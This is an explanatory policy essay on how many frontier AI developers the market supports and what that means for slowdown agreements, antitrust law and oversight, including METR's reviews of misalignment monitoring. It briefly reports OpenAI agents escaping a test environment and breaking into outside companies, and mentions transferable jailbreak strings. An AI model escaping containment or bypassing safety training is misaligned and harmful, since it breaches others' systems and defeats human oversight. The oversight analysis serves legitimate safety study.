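With w = 0.2, two developers need a δ of at least 0.63 and four need at least 0.94. Six can't sustain the agreement however patient they are, because a cheater permanently gets 20%, which is more than the sixth each would get by cooperating. Most leads in AI have lasted only months, which suggests w is low. It would be much higher if AI-assisted research made a small lead grow.

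On the other hand, a catastrophe would hurt the cheater too, and slowing down saves money. In the earlier example of Sutton's model, three developers in a $200 billion market each spend $14.8 billion on development and keep $7.4 billion. If all three halved their budgets, none would lose sales to the others, and each would keep $14.8 billion. A developer that secretly maintained its old budget would keep about $18.5 billion until the others found out. If the others then returned to their old budgets, a δ of only a third would be enough to sustain the agreement.

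That extra profit would come with models worth about 16% less to customers. An agreement to slow down can therefore be easier to keep than a price cartel, but the reason it is easier to keep also makes competition authorities suspicious of it.

### Two are few and four are many

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier laboratory experiments on Cournot competition and reports new ones with two to five firms under a common design. The participants acted as firms and chose how much to produce. With straight-line demand, total output in the Nash equilibrium is a third higher than a cartel would choose when there are two firms, and 60% higher when there are four. Pairs sometimes colluded by producing less than the equilibrium amount. Groups of three usually produced about the equilibrium amount, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the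 larger groups produced so much that the price fell almost to cost.

More practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran an experiment with 1,200 periods and confirmed an earlier finding that pairs slowly learn to collude. But none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the equilibrium level throughout.

These numbers don't hold in every setting. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a study by Waichman and colleagues in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. The result also applied only when players couldn't communicate.

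Talking makes collusion much easier. In an experiment by Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann, participants played firms setting prices in groups of two, four, six or eight, with or without a chat window. Communication raised profits at every group size, and it helped medium-sized groups most, because pairs often colluded without it. Three to six frontier developers are therefore probably too many to slow down together just by watching one another, but not if they can talk. However, the participants played for small sums, and none could gain a permanent lead by cheating.

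### How long real cartels last

Real cartels are often larger than the experiments without communication suggest. George Hay and Daniel Kelley studied 62 American price-fixing cases from the 1960s and early 1970s, and nearly 80% involved ten or fewer firms. Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer found a median of eight firms in 606 cases between 1910 and 1972. Cartel members usually talk to each other, and the largest cartels often had a trade association to organise them.

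Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, though some collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems.

Most of this evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught. A secret deal between two firms leaves fewer witnesses than one between twelve, so small cartels may be undercounted. Still, a slowdown that lasted as long as the average cartel would be longer than most proposals for AI require.

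### Developers outside the agreement

Four European and Japanese companies fixed the price of vitamin C from 1991 until 1995, when competition from Chinese producers helped end the cartel. The higher a cartel's price, the more an outsider can earn by selling just below it.

The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1973 why this problem grows with the number of firms, in a paper whose title describes four firms as few and six as many. In a simplified version of his model, the cartel fixes its output first and any outsiders then choose theirs. Suppose a cartel of all the firms would earn $100 billion. If one firm stays out, it earns $25 billion and the cartel's total falls to $50 billion. With four firms, each member of a complete cartel also earns $25 billion, so none has a reason to stay out. With six, each member earns only $16.7 billion, so each firm would rather stay out and let the others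 form the cartel.

For American developers, the most important outsiders are Chinese companies and anyone else who can build on open-weight models. If the members of an agreement slow down and outsiders don't, the members can delay the frontier by no more than the length of their lead. Suppose the members are six months ahead and slow to half their usual pace, while outsiders continue at full speed. The outsiders catch up after 12 months, by which time the members have made six months' worth of progress. If the members slow to three quarters of their usual pace, outsiders catch up after 24 months, and the members make 18 months' worth of progress. In both cases, the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been.

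Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. The leaders are now only four to eight months ahead, so gaining that much time would require either a longer lead or cooperation from developers outside the agreement. This assessment is too pessimistic if followers depend on the leaders' models and published methods, because they would slow down too. Restrictions on chip exports and distillation could also lengthen the lead. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so others can keep improving it even if its developer joins the agreement.

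*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for a treaty under which governments would postpone, potentially for decades, AI that is smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Amodei's milder plan combines safety talks between the United States and China with continued export controls. The two governments have taken a first step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

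### What developers have agreed on so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta are now members, but SpaceXAI, startups and smaller companies are not, according to Just Security. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three developers were using the forum to share information about attempts to distil their models. Such cooperation is easy to sustain because each member gains from it and none has to give up sales. It is therefore weak evidence that they could keep an agreement to slow down, although it could make such an agreement more useful by lengthening their lead.

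Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In June it said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic argued that stopping alone would only change which company was in front. The cartel condition leads to the same conclusion, because a developer that expects its rivals to continue gains little by cooperating.

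More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

Some developers did pause unilaterally that summer. OpenAI temporarily stopped training models after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. Fortune (2026) described training pauses at two leading companies that were preparing to go public and wanted to look careful without losing customers to a better model. A pause after an embarrassing incident is easier for a company to accept than one that lasts until safety research has caught up, so these pauses are weak evidence of how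 a longer agreement would fare.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz likewise reads the company's prospectus as committing it only to the evaluators, with the later steps depending on the rest of the industry.

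If the evaluators can discover a secret training run in three months instead of two years, the formula above allows up to 18 members instead of two. They could also check how a developer uses models it hasn't released. But they can help sustain an agreement only if they work at every member developer and can tell the other members what they find.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which a White House accord also encouraged. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves itself.

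### Whether a freeze would protect the leaders

Critics quickly objected to Amodei's September essay, saying that Anthropic was asking everyone to slow down while it was winning. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted that Anthropic made its June proposal days after reportedly filing confidentially to go public.

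Officials were suspicious too. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and exemptions from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October, the Trump administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning building barriers that protect a business from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

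Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, the others get a chance to catch up, and Anthropic has the most to lose. If everyone slows down by the same proportion, the ranking stays roughly the same. A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would mainly slow the leaders. A rule that required expensive tests of every model would be worse for small developers, which have fewer customers to share the cost.

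A shared slowdown could also make existing models more profitable. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors match it, so each week of delay to a release is expensive. But if all developers delay, each model stays near the frontier for longer. If a slowdown halved how fast prices fall, the model in the earlier example would stay profitable for 13 months instead of six and a half and earn about twice as much gross profit. The leaders therefore have a commercial motive for an industry-wide slowdown, even if their fears about safety are sincere.

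### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat agreements to restrict output as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by showing they had good reasons. A court could easily see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output.

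Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

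Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers pause work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous abilities. According to Felstead, the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Why it might or might not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Low | Nothing stops the others from continuing |
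| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | The auditor can detect cheating and order a pause |
| Developers sign a formal agreement with each other | High | It can include inspections and penalties |
| A law requires all of them to pause | Very low | The state can enforce it, but only within its reach |

An agreement to slow down, like a cartel, is more likely to last if its members commit themselves, inspect one another and punish cheating, but Felstead points out that these same features help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

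Developers have already run into antitrust problems. Amodei wrote in September that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, asking for three times their losses and an order to end the alleged agreement. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Public statements of support don't prove that the four companies agreed on any particular limit, but such a lawsuit gives their lawyers good reason to discourage more specific promises.

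Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Sharing information about security flaws or developing better tests is much less legally risky than agreeing on release dates, because it doesn't have to reduce what anyone sells. Competitors may also jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would limit competition. They can ask officials for advice on a planned collaboration too, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months.

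In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. In its response, the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, proposed asking whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Many joint safety projects would pass that test, but an agreement to slow down would have difficulty passing because it is meant to make models improve more slowly.

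Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety collaboration by copying an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill, would create an antitrust exemption for work on AI security. The threats it covers include stolen model weights and distillation, so it would help developers protect their lead, but it wouldn't necessarily let them agree to use that lead for safety.

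Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. The duty would also bind a developer that chose not to join a voluntary agreement, if it was within the law's reach.

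## What the number of developers means for oversight and policy

Agreements between developers are fragile and may be illegal, so much of the work of keeping frontier AI safe falls to regulators, auditors and independent evaluators. They have to find out what each developer's models can do and whether its precautions are good enough. Having few developers makes this easier, but it also gives each one more influence over the people checking it.

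### The cost of a close look

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In industries such as nuclear power, some regulators must approve one before a company can build or operate a plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same tool for AI. The developer states the conditions under which its argument holds, sets a safety target, argues that the system meets it and supplies evidence for each step. In one example, the target is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer might argue that its model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and cite the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

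With a safety case, the developer chooses its own methods and has to persuade a reviewer that its model is safe enough. The reviewer needs expertise, access to the model and plenty of time. A regulator can check fixed rules much faster, for example by confirming that a developer ran a required test. But experts don't yet know which precautions are sufficient for frontier AI, and rules can be out of date soon after they take effect.

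Buhl and colleagues list a small number of developers among the conditions that favour safety cases over fixed rules, because with fewer developers the total cost is lower and each review is likely to be quicker and more thorough. They think frontier AI probably meets this condition, since so few companies can afford to train the models, but they don't know whether that will last.

Suppose a regulator has 30 specialists, and a thorough review occupies six of them for two months. The regulator can then complete 30 reviews a year. If each developer releases five important models a year, three developers would use half of that capacity and six would use all of it. With sixteen developers, the regulator would have 80 models to review, and each team of six would have about three weeks per model. The number of models each developer releases matters as much as the number of developers, and OpenAI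 released at least four between September and November 2026.

Safety cases also add to a developer's fixed costs. Preparing a $20 million safety case would take less than 0.1% of the roughly $25 billion a year that OpenAI spends on research compute, but about 9% of the $216 million budget that Denain and Wu used for Z.ai. Requiring safety cases only from the leaders would hardly affect how many of them survive, but requiring them from every developer could drive out some of the followers.

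A safety case can also give false assurance. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the work on its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Buhl and colleagues cite that review, among others, as evidence that safety cases depend on a capable reviewer.

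### What METR could check

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section rests on eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm, and that Anthropic has considered the right dangers. Most of the evidence for such claims is inside the company.

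Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for METR, a non-profit evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

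Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have removed passages or vetoed publication, but did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone relying on the public version would probably have been too optimistic.

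METR has since had much better access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for Anthropic's July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

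METR could see more than before for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on them.

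Competition therefore reduces what the public can learn about safety. A developer with no rivals would not have this reason for secrecy, though it would also lack the incentive to be more open than its competitors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

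The criticism about authority is correct. The one about independence is harder to judge, because METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 edition, found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion, but METR had no power to make Anthropic act on this finding. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR relied on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, all provided by Anthropic.

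Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. Competitors would benefit too, because they mostly learn about one another's safety work from public reports, and sharing details in private is socially and legally difficult. When there are more developers, more of them can use each published method.

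Evaluators are scarce. Six people at each developer would mean 36 for six developers and 96 for sixteen, and AI companies pay a premium for people with the same skills. A lighter review can cover more companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Covering several companies at once also lets evaluators compare them, which would be impossible if there were only one developer.

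### Which developers the law covers

Legislators have mostly used the amount of computing used in training to decide which developers to regulate. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds.

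Epoch AI had already found more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025. At the prices that Denain and Wu used, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million, which many companies can afford. Iyngkarann Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 how many models different thresholds would cover.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Forecast (90% range, or median) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | European Union | 103–306 models by the end of 2028 |
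| 10^26 operations | California and New York | 45–148 models by the end of 2028 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run so far | Nowhere yet | 14–16 new models a year |

Kumar and Manning expected the number of new models above each fixed threshold to rise every year. A threshold that moves with the frontier would cover a fairly steady number, which a reviewer could plan for. But a model's dangerous abilities remain dangerous when more capable models appear, so a moving threshold would end review of some models that still need it.

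Thresholds based on training compute can also miss capable models. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold, yet V3 was considerably better than GPT-4, which exceeded the threshold.

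California's revenue test is stricter. Of the sixteen developers on Artificial Analysis's chart, about ten have revenue above $500 million or belong to groups that do. Four of these are Chinese, and California would have trouble enforcing its law against them. The other six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The law covers each of them only if it has also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Amazon and Microsoft, which aren't on the chart, might also qualify. A startup such as Safe Superintelligence could train a frontier model before it had any revenue and so escape the law's main duties.

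The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the law works mainly through publicity.

### The White House accord

The same six companies, with SpaceX representing its AI business, face the first deadlines under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

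A government can feasibly deal with six companies individually. But the deadline for choosing auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards, so companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Each company can pick a firm it expects to get on with, an old problem in financial auditing. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but not the law. The accord also leaves out the Chinese developers, and any other company that reaches the frontier will have to decide whether to join.

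### What a small number costs

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. The economists George Stigler and Mancur Olson gave reasons to expect more of it in concentrated industries. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $9 billion to an industry. With three equal firms, each gains $3 billion and has good reason to pay for lobbyists. With 300 firms, each gains $30 million and may prefer to let the others pay.

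In 2026, Anthropic shared a draft AI bill with Congress that would have overridden much of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better, but pointed out that the company had supported SB 53 and argued for a stronger version of it. Although offering Congress a draft isn't capture, it shows how much legislators may depend on the companies they want to regulate, because few other people know enough to write the technical parts.

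*From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that developers devise safety practices, because they know more than regulators do. It calls a collaborative relationship vital but also recommends close oversight, since developers don't bear most of the harm they might cause. These aims can conflict. Buhl and colleagues warn that a regulator that judges safety cases may have more room to do developers favours, and may never develop expertise of its own.

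American aviation shows the benefits and risks of overseeing very few companies. The Federal Aviation Administration oversees one domestic manufacturer of large airliners, Boeing, and lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Flying became extremely safe under this arrangement. But Boeing withheld important information about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. A government can therefore punish a company it depends on, but doing so is very disruptive. Suspending one of three frontier AI developers would disrupt many more businesses than suspending one of thirty.

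A small number of models can also spread the same flaw through society. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If everyone uses one model, there is a 10% chance that everyone is affected. If four models have equal shares and fail independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one fails, but only a 0.01% chance that all four do. On average, 10% of users are affected either way. Four models are still much safer if society can cope with losing a quarter of its AI systems but not all of them.

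Independence is doubtful, though, because developers use similar methods and data, and followers may copy flaws when they train on a leader's answers. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that bypass a model's safety training. The strings also worked, to varying degrees, on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Having several developers therefore gives less protection than the calculation suggests.

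### The case for one project

Some proposals would merge American or Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research non-profit Forethought, examines how this would affect racing, power and security.

Merging the projects would end racing between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. Merging would achieve less if regulation could restrain several separate companies, or if those companies raised each other's safety standards.

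The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. The project could pool its members' chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, pooling would increase compute by as much as about eleven months of growth. Forethought points out that a longer lead would let the United States slow down later, at the most dangerous stage.

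However, China could respond by merging its own developers. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. It might provoke attempts to slow it down, such as a blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. And if the government justified the project as a way of beating China, pausing would be politically difficult, however large its lead.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world might have only much weaker ones. Close ties to the US government would remove another independent centre of power. In the worst case, a small group could secretly make the AI loyal to itself and use it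 to seize control of the country.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. Many companies might adapt and sell the project's models, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But a government can repeal such rules, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and would probably get more government help with security. If each of four projects had an independent 5% chance of losing its model weights to thieves, the chance of at least one theft would be about 19%. A single project would be safer as long as its own chance of theft stayed below that. But it would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves.

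Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that private companies can't protect their models from foreign spies, and that a government's chain of command and constitutional limits check power better than a company's board does. This is a serious objection to leaving development with one private monopolist, but it is less persuasive against having several competing companies under public supervision.

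Forethought also says its conclusion could be wrong if regulation fails to restrain racing between companies, if adequate security is possible only in a single project, or if China is unable to speed up. Its assessment depends, too, on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts that risk below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

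Economies of scale could leave only one project anyway, which would make the question moot. Forethought replies that a second project has reason to enter once revenue is more than double the cost of training. That would be right if competition didn't affect prices. In the Cournot model, a second developer lowers the price for both, so revenue must be at least four times the fixed cost for it to enter. The range in which only one project survives is therefore wider than Forethought suggests, but AI revenue is growing fast enough that Forethought's conclusion may still hold.

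### Regulating developers like utilities

If costs leave only one or two developers, a government can accept this and regulate them as it regulates power grids. Narechania and Sitaraman recommend tools from this kind of regulation, such as requiring suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms. They also recommend structural separation, which would keep a model developer from competing with the applications that depend on it. In a 2023 draft, Vipra and Korinek suggested a milder combination. Competition authorities would stop a monopoly in models from spreading to other markets, and regulators would set standards for safety, reliability and privacy, because customers with few alternatives can't enforce those standards by switching to another developer.

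Price regulation would be harder. In the first section's example, a regulated price equal to the marginal cost of $50 would leave a monopolist $10 billion short, so a regulator would probably allow $150. Utility regulators usually calculate this from a formula:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × capital invested.

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this kind of formula encourages companies to invest too much. If the allowed return is 10% and capital costs 7%, every extra $10 billion of data centres adds $300 million a year to profit. An AI developer regulated this way would earn more by buying more chips, an incentive that a government worried about racing should not want to create.

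AI prices also change too quickly for cost-based price regulation. An American electricity company commonly waits most of a year for a decision on its rates. In Roodman and Bye's data, the lowest price of a given AI ability fell about 13-fold a year, so an approved price would be far too high by the time it took effect. Rules on equal access go out of date much more slowly because they don't depend on costs.

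The case for any of this is weaker with several good developers, because applications can switch between them.

### Paying for more developers

A government can also try to increase the number of developers. The simplest way is to subsidise an entrant, but an incumbent may leave as a result. In the earlier Cournot example, the market supports four developers, and with a fifth, each would fall $2 billion a year short of covering its fixed cost. If the government covers the newcomer's shortfall, the other four still lose $2 billion a year each, and one of them will eventually leave. Keeping all five would take subsidies of $2 billion a year for each developer, or $10 billion a year in total.

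A public option, which Narechania and Sitaraman also support, would be a developer or computing service run by the state. It would need roughly $25 billion a year for research compute to stay at the frontier, about as much as NASA's budget. Staying a year behind would cost about an eighth of that, or $3 billion, at the rates used earlier. A model a year behind could still limit what private developers charge for ordinary work, and universities could study it without a company's permission. Swiss public institutions released a smaller open model, Apertus, in 2025.

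A public model a year behind the frontier probably adds little to racing among the leading developers. Another leading developer would add more, and would also give thieves one more target and reviewers one more company to examine. Governments that fund entrants to increase competition should expect to spend more on oversight too.

### Waiting

Competition law will still give the market some protection if governments follow Goldstein and Salib's advice and leave it alone for now. In a market with four equal firms, a merger of two raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 1,250 points, from 2,500 to 3,750. Under their guidelines, American regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. They could therefore challenge a merger between leading developers under existing law, though deals for staff and licences, such as Microsoft's with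 Inflection, are harder to stop.

The harm from waiting depends on whether a government can correct its mistake later. While leads last only four to eight months, a government that waits an extra year will probably still find several developers in the market. If AI-assisted research starts to widen the leader's advantage, an extra year could be too long. Regulators could decide now what would make them act. For example, they could act if one developer gains a lead of more than a year among released models, or if two frontier developers leave the market. They would also need information about unreleased models, which evaluators inside the companies could provide.

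Forethought suggests that the leader in that situation might have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips. If chips give a fourfold gain each year and better methods nearly threefold, a model trained with a tenth as much is about eleven months behind. Rivals are already closer than that without help, so the rule on weights would matter only if the lead grew.

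### Matching the policy to the number

| Policy | If one developer can survive | If a few can | If many can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual safety cases | Cheap, but reviewers have nobody to compare it with | Affordable | Affordable only for the most capable models |
| One official project | Decides who controls the monopoly | Ends competition that would have lasted | Works only if the law stops everyone else |
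| Equal-access rules | Strong case | Useful where developers favour their own products | Little need |
| Public option | Gives customers an alternative | Limits prices but may displace a private developer | Adds little |
| Waiting | Risky | Reasonable while leads are short | Reasonable for competition, but not for safety |

Nobody knows which column applies, so measures that help in all three are attractive. They include better protection for model weights, tests for secret loyalties and more published evidence about risk. Forethought favours this kind of work and thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

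The number of organisations that train frontier models can also differ from the number that sell them. In one of Forethought's designs, a central project does only the pretraining and safety testing, and private companies adapt the resulting model and compete for customers. Britain's electricity market has a similar structure, with rival suppliers selling power over the same wires. Society would pay for the most expensive stage only once, and reviewers could concentrate on one base model. But every product would inherit that model's flaws, and the companies would all depend on the project to share its latest work.
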